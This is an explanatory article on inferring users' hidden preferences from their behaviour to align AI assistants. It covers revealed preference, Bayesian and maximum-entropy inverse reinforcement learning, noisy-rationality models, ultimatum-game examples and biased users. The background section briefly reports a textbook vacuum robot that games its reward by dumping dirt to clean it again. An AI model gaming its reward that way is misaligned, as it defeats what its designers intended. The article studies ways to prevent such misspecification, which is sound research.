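# Inferring a user's hidden preferences from observed behavior as a way to align AI assistants

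## Background: learning what someone wants by watching what they do

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. Artificial intelligence researchers study it as a way to align AI assistants, that is, to make them act as their users intend. An assistant here means any AI system that observes a user and acts for or with them. Suppose a user asks one to buy the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The cheapest ticket costs $180 and includes an eleven-hour layover, while a direct flight costs $215. An assistant that follows the instruction literally buys the $180 ticket, and many travelers would be annoyed. The user never mentioned layovers, perhaps because a human travel agent would not have needed telling. The user's earlier bookings might have shown the assistant that they regularly pay a little more to avoid a long wait.

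Omissions like this one are hard to prevent by writing longer instructions. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that such an agent is indifferent to anything its designers left out of the reward. The designers must therefore specify both what to do and the much larger set of things not to do. They easily forget the things not to do, because the world around them already satisfies most of those preferences. A stated objective can also be wrong. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

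### Ways to convey a wish

Besides giving instructions, people can convey their wishes through written principles, through ratings of an assistant's answers, or through their ordinary behavior.

The AI company Anthropic pioneered Constitutional AI, in which a list of written principles, called a constitution, guides the model's behavior across many domains (*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026). In the original method, the model criticizes and revises its own answers and is then trained further on feedback from an AI (*Beyond Preferences*, 2026). A principle applies to far more situations than a single instruction, but people may endorse principles too easily. Most people agree that an AI should "be helpful", but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that this agreement may not reflect any considered value. "AI should be honest" may also draw a different level of support from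 "AI should not deceive users", although the paper treats the two as logically equivalent.

Ratings are the most common source of training data for alignment. Typically people compare two answers to the same request, and developers train the model to produce answers more like the preferred one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ratings work well where judging a result is easier than producing it, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes this is true of many tasks. But the raters are often not the people who will use the assistant. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls these annotators' power enormous, because their preferences shape the model.

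Observed behavior can reveal what users want even when they can't put it into words. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, gives the example of driving, where it is difficult to write down how to trade off the various aims, though drivers do so on every trip. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rawat and Rust (2026), describes a Google Maps project that inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips, including how they weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on those preferences improved the project's measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

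Ratings overlap with behavior, because picking the better of two answers is itself an observed choice, and much of the same mathematics applies to both. In practice, though, annotators rarely experience the consequences of their choices, as travelers do when they choose a route.

### Preferences, rewards and the user model

A preference is a ranking of outcomes, such as a traveler ranking a direct flight above a cheaper one with a layover. A utility function describes preferences with numbers, giving higher numbers to more wanted outcomes. The traveler's utility function might be minus the fare in dollars, minus 10 for every hour of layover. A $180 ticket with an 11-hour layover then scores −180 − 110 = −290, and a $215 direct flight scores −215. The units are arbitrary. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying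 all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which behavior is best. They compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars.

In many tasks, an agent makes a long series of choices, each of which affects the next. Researchers model these tasks with a reward function, the step-by-step form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent aims for a high total over time. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action.

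To infer a user's preferences from the behavior it observes, an assistant needs a user model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to behavior, including through errors and biases. Nobody can infer a reward function from a policy without assuming something about how the two relate (AIhub, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2023). Suppose the traveler sees both flights and buys the direct one. If the assistant assumes that people always buy the ticket they like best, it can infer that avoiding eleven hours of layover is worth at least the $35 difference in fare to this traveler, or about $3.18 an hour. Inversion means running the user model backward in this way, from an observed choice to the preferences that would explain it.

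The inference depends heavily on the assumed model of how the traveler chooses. If this traveler instead reads only the first three search results, and the cheap ticket was fourth, the same purchase is no evidence about layovers.

### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists worked on this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed what became the theory of revealed preference, which holds that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. A consistent consumer will then never buy the second bundle when the first is affordable. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases passes a more elaborate consistency test, some utility function explains all of them. Critics objected that an observer can rarely tell which alternatives the buyer turned down, and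 that the theory assumes constant preferences even though changing one's mind is not irrational.

Real choices are seldom perfectly consistent, and later economists built models that allow for this. In 1973, Daniel McFadden treated choices as partly random to the observer, because the chooser responds to things the observer cannot see. In 1987, John Rust extended the approach to sequences of choices made with future consequences in mind, a field now called dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes typical uses, such as a labor economist observing how workers choose between job offers or a health economist studying how physicians weigh the risks and benefits of treatments. Control engineers had their own version, which Rawat and Rust trace to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964.

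Economists infer preferences, rather than only predicting behavior from past behavior, because preferences carry over to circumstances nobody has yet observed. For example, Denmark has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rates have varied so little that past behavior is almost no guide to what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other tax rates. It found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The same reasoning applies to an AI assistant that books travel. If it only copies past bookings, it has little basis for choosing when a new airline or night train appears, but an estimate of how much the traveler would pay to avoid an hour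 of waiting still applies.

Computer scientists took up the problem in the late 1990s. Russell (1998), in the extended abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the general problem of recovering an agent's reward function from its behavior, now known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from a reward function and looking for good behavior. Russell drew on earlier work in economics, citing papers by Rust and by the economist Thomas Sargent. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to help scientists find out what reward an animal or a person is pursuing, and to obtain reward functions for training machines. A reward function is often a much shorter description of a task than a full list of what to do in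 every situation. They also found a problem that remains in the field today: many different reward functions can fit the same behavior equally well. Their algorithms choose among them with a heuristic that favors reward functions that most clearly distinguish the observed behavior from the alternatives.

IRL became a proposal for making AI safe when researchers connected it to a worry that Norbert Wiener had expressed in 1960, that anyone who hands a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered the simplest way to use IRL against this worry, in which a robot watches a person, learns the person's reward function and adopts it. They found two flaws. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that coffee is rewarding and then pursue coffee for itself. This is easy to fix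 by giving the robot the fixed aim of getting the human what the human wants. Second, standard IRL assumes that the human does the task efficiently and ignores the observer, but a person who knows that a robot is learning would do better to slow down and teach. As a remedy, they proposed the assistance game, in which user and assistant share one reward function that only the user knows.

Leike and colleagues later built a broader research program on the same hope. Its first assumption is that machines can learn users' intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They offer modest support for this, noting that most humans manage to learn what others want and that machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts. They set aside the question of whose preferences an assistant should serve when users disagree.

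### The ultimatum and dictator games

Two simple games from experimental economics are convenient for testing preference inference. In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. The dictator game is the same, except that the second player can't reject the split.

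If both players in the ultimatum game cared only about their own money, the responder would accept any positive offer, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. The proposer, knowing this, would offer the smallest amount possible. In the dictator game, a dictator who cared only about their own money would give nothing.

People do not play the ultimatum game this way. Werner Güth and two students published the first experiment on it in 1982, and thousands more have followed. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), a survey of this literature, reports that the most common offer is an equal split and that offers average around 40 to 50 percent of the sum. Responders almost always accept offers of that size. They accept smaller offers less often, and below 20 percent the acceptance rate quickly approaches zero. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum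 Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that offers averaged 40 percent and that responders rejected 16 percent of them. Rejections were rarer when the sum at stake was larger.

The rejections are more informative than the offers. A responder who turns down 15 dollars out of 100 gives up 15 dollars to leave the other player with nothing, and Güth and Kocher argue that noise or confusion cannot explain this. Generous offers are harder to interpret because, as *Social preferences across different populations* notes, they could come from fairness or from fear of rejection. People reject low offers so often that a proposer who cares only about money does best by offering between 40 and 50 percent. Economists turned to the dictator game to separate the two motives.

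Dictators, whose offers can't be rejected, give less than proposers in the ultimatum game. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis still found that 64 percent of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3 percent of the sum. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a later re-analysis that found Engel's results robust with one important exception, the effect of letting dictators take money as well as give it. Giving also falls by about half under double-blind conditions, where not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. In the ultimatum game, splits moved from one half toward one third when players had bid at auction for their roles. So the games measure something real about people's preferences, but what they measure varies with the setting.

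Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple utility function for such behavior in 1999. It describes inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs:

utility = own payoff − α × (shortfall) − β × (lead)

The shortfall is how much less the player gets than the other player, and the lead is how much more. Whichever does not apply is zero. The weight α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. A player with both weights at zero cares only about money. Take a responder with α = 0.5 who gets an offer of 20 out of 100:

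20 − 0.5 × (80 − 20) = −10

Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and has a utility of zero, so this responder rejects. With α = 0.2, the same offer is worth 20 − 12 = 8, and the responder accepts. The formula cannot explain the small number of responders who reject offers of more than half, because no value of β below 1 produces that choice.

The ultimatum game suits a test of preference inference partly because it combines simple rules with complex motives. It has two players and two moves, and both players know the amounts at stake. Güth and Kocher call the motives behind the decisions "extremely diverse", and recall the psychologist Amnon Rapoport telling one of them that the game is among the most complex in experimental economics. An assistant that bargains for its user cannot assume that the user wants as much money as possible, because many users don't. It has to find out how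 much this user cares about the other player's share.

Working backward from choices to preferences takes very little arithmetic in this game. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder who never makes mistakes and rejects 20 out of 100 must have an α of at least one third, because with any smaller value they would accept. The experimenter can also know the right answer in advance, by writing a simulated player with chosen preferences, whereas nobody can look up what an hour of layover is worth to a real traveler. An assistant can then watch the simulated player, and the researcher can compare the assistant's later offers with the ones those preferences imply. Social Contract AI did this with a language-model assistant.

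## How observed choices are turned into an estimate of preferences

People choose inconsistently, so most methods let each choice make some preferences more probable and others less, without ruling any out. If responders in the ultimatum game never made mistakes, every choice would rule out some values of α. Rejecting a fifth of the sum, for example, would rule out any α below one third. But someone might accept $2 out of $10 one day and reject $3 the next. No value of α explains both choices, so an assistant that assumed responders never made mistakes would have no hypothesis left.

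### Bayes' rule applied to choices

The calculation has five steps:

1. The assistant lists candidate utility functions, such as the Fehr–Schmidt formula with several different values of α.
2. It gives each candidate a prior, which is the candidate's probability before the assistant has seen any choices.
3. For each candidate, it computes the likelihood, which is how probable the observed choice would be if the user had those preferences.
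4. It multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the results are the posterior probabilities.
5. When the user makes another choice, it returns to step 3 with the posterior in place of the prior.

The user model enters at step 3, because a likelihood is a statement about how preferences produce choices.

### The noisily rational choice rule

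The most common user model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

probability of an option = exp(λ × its utility) ÷ sum of exp(λ × utility) over all options

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Every option has some chance of being chosen, and a better option always has a higher chance than a worse one. When there are only two options and one is better by an amount d, the person chooses it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λd)), so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. With λ = 1 and utility measured in dollars, a person picks the better option 73 percent of the time if it is better by $1, 88 percent if by $2, and 98 percent if by $4.

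The precision, λ, sets how reliable the person's choices are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that at zero they choose at random, and as λ grows toward infinity they always choose the best option. A value of λ means nothing without a unit of utility, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes about its own games. A λ of 1 with utility measured in dollars is equivalent to a λ of 0.01 with utility measured in cents, so a programmer who switched from dollars to cents and left λ at 1 would be assuming almost perfect choice.

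The exponential form follows from an assumption, dating back to Luce's work in 1959, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Pitis (2026) sets out the argument in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Suppose the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the difference in their utilities. The odds of A over B, multiplied by the odds of B over C, must equal the odds of A over C. Adding two utility differences must therefore multiply the odds, and if better options must also have better odds, only an exponential function does this. The proof needs at least three options. When the only choice is to accept or reject, any increasing function of the utility difference would satisfy the assumption, so the exponential is partly a convenience there.

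Pitis also warns that the assumption fails when options resemble each other. In a textbook example, a commuter is indifferent between a train and a red bus, and the rule gives each a probability of one half. If the city adds a blue bus, the rule gives all three vehicles one third, so the train's probability falls even though the new bus differs from the red one only in color.

Researchers also use the rule outside games and travel. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that demonstrations, comparisons between two outcomes, and a person pushing a robot away or switching it off can all be treated as noisily rational choices. An assistant can therefore combine these different kinds of evidence on a common scale. The standard way of learning from ratings in RLHF uses the same rule, usually with λ fixed in advance (as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by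 Altering Rationality* (2026) describes). Fixing λ means treating people's errors as random noise of constant strength, although many of them are systematic.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant observes a responder who receives offers of a share of $10. The assistant gives α values of 0, 0.5 and 1 a prior probability of one third each, and assumes λ = 1. If the responder rejects an offer, both players get nothing and the responder's utility is zero.

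The proposer offers $2 and would keep $8. The responder would get $6 less than the proposer, so accepting has a utility of 2 − 6α. The responder rejects the offer.

| α | Prior | Utility of accepting $2 | Probability of rejecting | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.333 | −4 | 0.982 | 0.327 | 0.536 |

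The products add to 0.611, and dividing each by that sum gives posteriors of about 0.07, 0.40 and 0.54. A responder who cared only about money would reject $2 just 12 percent of the time, so that hypothesis loses most of its probability. The evidence only weakly distinguishes the other two values, because both kinds of responder would usually reject.

Next the proposer offers $3. The shortfall is now $4, and accepting has a utility of 3 − 4α. The responder accepts.

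| α | Prior | Utility of accepting $3 | Probability of accepting | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.292 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 0.536 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.144 | 0.290 |

The sum is 0.498, so the posteriors are about 0.12, 0.59 and 0.29. The middle value is now the most probable because it is the only one under which each choice was the better option.

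The assistant can already use this posterior to answer offers on the responder's behalf. The posterior mean of α is 0.58, so accepting $3 has an expected utility of 3 − 4 × 0.58, or about 0.7, while accepting $2 has an expected utility of about −1.5. The assistant should therefore accept $3 and reject $2.

An assistant that knows how people generally behave can start from a better prior. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt proposed a rough distribution to fit the evidence from ultimatum games. It puts 30 percent of people at each of the three values above and 10 percent at an α of 4, who reject offers even slightly below an equal split. Adding this fourth group changes the first posterior, giving α = 4 a probability of 0.15 after the rejection. It makes no visible difference to the second posterior, because a person with α = 4 would almost never accept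 $3, so the group's probability falls below one in a million.

What the assistant assumes about λ matters more. The table shows the posteriors after the same two choices, starting again from equal priors.

| λ | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3 | less than 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With λ at zero, choices are random and carry no information about preferences. With λ at 0.1, the assistant learns almost nothing and leans very slightly toward α = 1. With λ at 3, it is 95 percent sure of α = 0.5 after watching two decisions. If the responder is much less reliable than λ = 3 implies, the assistant is overconfident.

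In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when λ, the assumed reliability of the expert, is wrong. They simulated experts moving around small grids at four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, and ran their method assuming each level in turn. With few demonstrations, the method predicted the expert's best action most accurately when it assumed a less reliable expert than the real one. Overall, a slight underestimate of λ did less harm than an overestimate. This may be because a low λ keeps the assistant from reading too much into a handful of choices.

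Observing more choices improves the estimate of a preference only if those choices depend on it. *Ultimatum Game*, a worked programming example, runs the same kind of calculation with three unknown weights, for money, for being behind and for being ahead. Each weight can take five values from 0 to 1, which makes 125 candidate combinations. When an imaginary responder accepts $3 out of $10 four times in a row, the average estimate of the weight on being behind falls from 0.50 to 0.30, 0.22, 0.17 and then 0.14, so each repetition changes the estimate less. The estimate for being ahead stays at 0.50, because none of these offers would put the responder ahead. In another run, that estimate rises from 0.47 to 0.70 when the responder turns down $8.

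### From single choices to sequences of actions

Accepting an offer ends the game, but a driver's left turn makes sense only in light of where it leads. To handle such behavior, researchers describe the user's situation as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, γ, R):

- S is the set of states, such as the road segments a driver can be on.
- A is the set of actions, such as the turns available.
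- T gives the probability of each next state after an action. It depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- R is the reward function, which may depend on the state alone or on the action as well.

The assistant knows everything in this list except R, and it has a record of the states the user was in and the actions they took. To judge an action, it needs the action's long-run value, written Q*(s, a). This is the total discounted reward that the user would expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward:

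Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ × expected value of the best behavior from the next state on

Suppose a hungry person can stop at a café one step away, worth 4, or walk to a restaurant two steps away, worth r. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the café has a long-run value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the restaurant 0.81 × r. If the person walks past the café, reward functions with r above about 4.4 become more likely and those with a lower r become less likely.

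#### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), applied Bayes' rule to this problem. In the usual form of their method, the choice rule is the same as before, with Q* in place of utility:

probability of action a in state s = exp(λ × Q*(s, a)) ÷ sum of exp(λ × Q*(s, b)) over all actions b

The posterior probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior times the product of the probabilities of each observed choice under that reward function. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the user follows a fixed policy, so the method assumes the user is not learning or exploring while the assistant watches.

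The prior can include knowledge about the task. If most states are probably neutral, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that concentrates each state's reward near zero. If the task has a few goals and everything else is penalized, they suggest a prior with peaks at the low and high ends of the reward range. For simulated adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighboring states, and it recovered the true rewards better than general-purpose priors did.

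Their method returns a posterior distribution over reward functions, since several usually fit the same behavior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the average reward function under the posterior, so an assistant does not need to plan for each reward function separately. The responder example is a one-step case of this result, which is why the average α of 0.58 was enough to decide which offers to accept.

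#### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied noisy rationality to whole paths. They describe each state by a list of features, such as road type or number of lanes, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. When actions have certain outcomes, as turns on a road map do, the rule is:

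probability of a path = exp(total reward of the path) ÷ sum of exp(total reward) over all paths

There is no separate λ, because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling the driver's precision.

The algorithm starts with a set of weights, computes the average path they predict, and compares it with the paths drivers took. If drivers make three left turns per trip and the current weights predict five, the algorithm raises the penalty for a left turn. It stops when the predicted and observed averages match. Many distributions over paths would match the observed averages, and the exponential rule gives the one with maximum entropy, which favors no path more than those averages require.

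| | Bayesian IRL | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | The decision process without R, observed states and actions, a prior over reward functions, and λ | The decision process without R, observed paths, and features for each state |
| Applies noisy rationality to | Each action separately | The whole path |
| Puts out | A probability for each reward function | One set of feature weights, and a probability for each path |

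Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from the start and end points alone. The predicted route covered at least 90 percent of the real one on 53.0 percent of trips. Predicting the fastest route achieved this on 43.1 percent of trips. A model that applied noisy rationality to each turn, as Bayesian IRL does, achieved it on 50.4 percent. Most of the gain over predicting the fastest route came from learning what drivers care about besides time, not from the choice between the two noise models.

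The two models can still disagree. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths between two points, where paths 1 and 2 begin with the same turn and split later. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. The turn-by-turn model gives path 3 one half and the others one quarter each, and it gives different probabilities for the return trip. They treat this as a defect because equally good paths should be equally likely. That is less clear if paths 1 and 2 share most of their length, because a driver may see them as almost the same option, like the red and blue buses.

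The features can also represent moral or social values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn both how well an action serves each value and how each agent weighs the values against one another. One of their two simulated tests uses a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The values in that test are correlated, which makes an agent's weights harder to learn.

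### Inferring a reward function compared with copying behavior

An assistant could learn to do whatever the user does in each situation, without inferring preferences. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form, behavior cloning, trains a model to predict the user's next action. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists three cases in which an inferred reward function is often the better choice: when the assistant must outperform the user, when it must work in new environments, and when people need to understand its goals.

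Estimating preferences has an advantage over copying choices when the environment changes. Suppose that in the responder example, a rejection now pays each player $2 instead of nothing. An assistant that had copied the responder would still accept $3. An assistant with an average α of 0.58 would calculate that accepting is worth about 0.7 and rejecting is worth 2, so it would reject.

The example also shows how an assistant can do better than the person it learned from. A noisily rational responder with α = 0.5 mistakenly accepts $2 about 27 percent of the time. An assistant that perfectly copied the responder would make that mistake equally often, but one that had correctly inferred α would always reject the offer.

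These advantages are smaller when the environment stays the same. Bajgar and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with behavior cloning on two Atari video games, training each on 20 recorded games by an expert program. The Bayesian method averaged 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, while cloning averaged 19.1 and 597. In simpler landing and driving simulations, cloning also reached the expert's level once it had enough demonstrations. Because the methods were tested in the same environments as the demonstrations, these results are only weak evidence for or against the main argument for inferring rewards. In a new environment, an assistant can turn a reward function into good behavior only if it can predict what its actions will do there. Ramachandran and Amir left open how well an inferred reward function carries over when actions have different effects for the user and for the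 assistant.

### Where the computation becomes expensive

Three values of α are easy to check one by one, but if each square of an eight-by-eight grid can have one of five reward levels, there are more than 10^44 possible reward functions. Chan and van der Schaar's *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls exact inference intractable even in the simplest setting.

Ramachandran and Amir solved this by sampling. Their algorithm starts from a random reward function, changes it slightly, and compares the posterior probabilities of the new and old versions. It always moves to the new version if that is more probable, and sometimes moves even if it is less probable. Over many steps, it visits reward functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The algorithm needs only the ratio of two candidates' probabilities, so it never has to compute the sum over all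 candidates that step 4 of Bayes' rule requires.

Each comparison still takes a lot of computation, because finding Q* for a new reward function means working out the best behavior for it from scratch. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the work by keeping the previous best policy and updating it only when it was no longer the best. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) reports that repeatedly solving for Q* still typically restricted Bayesian IRL to small problems, often with a few hand-picked features.

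The calculation is much cheaper in the other direction. If the assistant starts from a guess about the long-run values, it can find the reward in one step, by subtracting the discounted value of the best next action:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × expected value of the best Q* in the next state

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this shortcut to sample long-run values instead of rewards. This avoids a planning problem that the older approach may have to solve thousands of times. The 2026 method by Bajgar and colleagues replaces the sampling with a neural network that estimates the distribution directly, and is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw screen images. On 100 random grids, the 2026 method's 90 percent ranges contained the true reward about 90 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for Chan and van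 der Schaar's faster but overconfident approximation.

Maximum-entropy IRL has a different bottleneck because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, which makes listing them all infeasible. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backward from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forward from the start to find how often a driver would reach each road. To save more time on the Pittsburgh data, they considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes.

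Faster methods still require a correct user model. In their main experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave the 2026 method the same λ they had used to generate the demonstrations, but a real person's λ is not known in advance.

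## Users who are not fully rational

Even with the right value of λ, a noisily rational user model would misread many people. It treats mistakes as random, so it expects a person to choose the better option most of the time. But many human errors are systematic, and a person repeats them whenever the same situation comes up. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what they value.

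### A mistake that repeats

One well-studied bias of this kind is hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest model, a person values a future reward at its full value divided by one plus the delay in days. Such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100.

Suppose a person is walking toward a salad bar that lies two steps beyond a donut shop. The salad is worth 10 to them and a donut is worth 6. The table shows how they value each one along the way.

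| Steps to the donut shop | Donut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.50 | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 |
| 2 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2.00 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2.00 |
| 1 | 6 ÷ 2 = 3.00 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.50 |
| 0 | 6 ÷ 1 = 6.00 | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 |

The person prefers the salad when they are three steps from the donut shop but strongly prefers the donut at the door. An ordinary discount factor γ cannot produce this switch. With γ = 0.9, the two extra steps to the salad multiply its value by 0.81. If the salad is worth 10 and the donut 6, the salad wins by 8.1 to 6 at the door and by the same ratio from any distance.

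Suppose an assistant sees only what the person eats. It considers two hypotheses, the true values and the reverse, in which the donut is worth 10 and the salad 6. It gives them equal priors and assumes noisy rationality with λ = 1. Under the true values, the salad is better by 4, and a noisily rational person would choose the donut only 1.8 percent of the time. Seeing the person choose the donut once therefore raises the probability of the reversed values from 50 to 98 percent. After five donuts, the odds favor the wrong hypothesis by about 485 million to one.

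Seeing more kinds of behavior does not fix the problem. Suppose each day, three steps before the donut shop, the person asks the assistant for directions to the salad bar, and then stops for a donut anyway. After ten days the assistant has seen ten choices of each food. A noisily rational model fits this record best when it assigns the two foods equal value, so it predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either food at each place, even though the person does the same thing every day.

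An assistant that allowed for hyperbolic discounting could explain all twenty choices. If the donut is worth 6, the requests for directions imply that the salad is worth more than 9, because otherwise the person would already have preferred the donut. The stops at the donut shop imply that the salad is worth less than 18.

### Inferring biases together with preferences

An assistant rarely knows in advance which biases a person has, so Evans and colleagues infer the biases along with the preferences. Each hypothesis specifies how much the person values each option, what they believe about the world, whether they discount hyperbolically and how steeply, and how noisy their choices are. The method applies Bayes' rule as before, but to a larger set of hypotheses.

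The method also distinguishes people who foresee their own temptations from people who do not. A naive person plans as if their present ranking will last, so they set out for the salad and end up with a donut. A sophisticated person, four steps before the donut shop, predicts that the direct route will end in a donut, which they currently value at 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2. They take a detour that avoids the shop, because even with one extra step they value the salad at 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. Under a noisily rational model, the longer walk can only be a mistake or a sign that the person enjoys walking.

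Evans and colleagues tried the method on a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. In one episode, a person takes the shortest route toward the cafe but turns into a donut store on the way, although the other branch was closer to where they started. This route makes little sense for someone who simply wanted a donut or the cafe. The model inferred that either the person's choices were very noisy or the person was naive and valued the cafe more than the donut store, but not by too much.

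A person's behavior can also be explained by false beliefs. In another episode, a person takes a long route past the noodle shop to get to the cafe. If the noodle shop is closed, the person may have been avoiding the donut store, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model allows for both explanations.

To check whether these inferences were reasonable, the researchers asked people to interpret the same episodes. One group of 120 people, who had also seen earlier evidence that the person liked the cafe best, rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Another 71 people saw a single episode without that background and wrote their own explanations. The model and this second group had the same top three kinds of explanation, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation.

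In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone visit the donut store twice and the cafe once, by the long route. The model assigned a 59 percent probability to the person preferring the cafe, and 54 percent of the participants also concluded that the person preferred it. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise.

The 54 percent has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. The result is stronger evidence that people don't simply count visits than that they share the model's conclusion. Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that the model is accurate, because the person on the map was fictional and had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

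### Limited computation, attention and memory

People also miss the best option because finding it takes too much thought. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe someone in a maze who goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the same person goes to the blue star. Noisy rationality cannot explain the change because its formula depends only on how good each option is, not on how hard the person must think to discover that.

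One way to model such users is with an inference budget, which is the number of reasoning steps a person takes before acting. The assistant cannot observe the budget, so it infers the budget along with the rewards. The method suits reasoning procedures that can stop at any point and give their best answer so far. Running such a procedure for 20 steps also produces the answers for every smaller budget, so testing many budgets takes little more computation than testing only the largest.

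Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on mazes, chess, and a game in which a speaker describes one of three colors so that a listener can pick it out. In the color game, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions of the next move in the mazes and chess, and of the intended color in the color game.

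| Task | Players | With inferred budgets | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Simulated | 44 | 20 |
| Colors, players grouped by skill | People | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colors, rounds grouped by difficulty | People | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | People | 44.2 | 43.8 |

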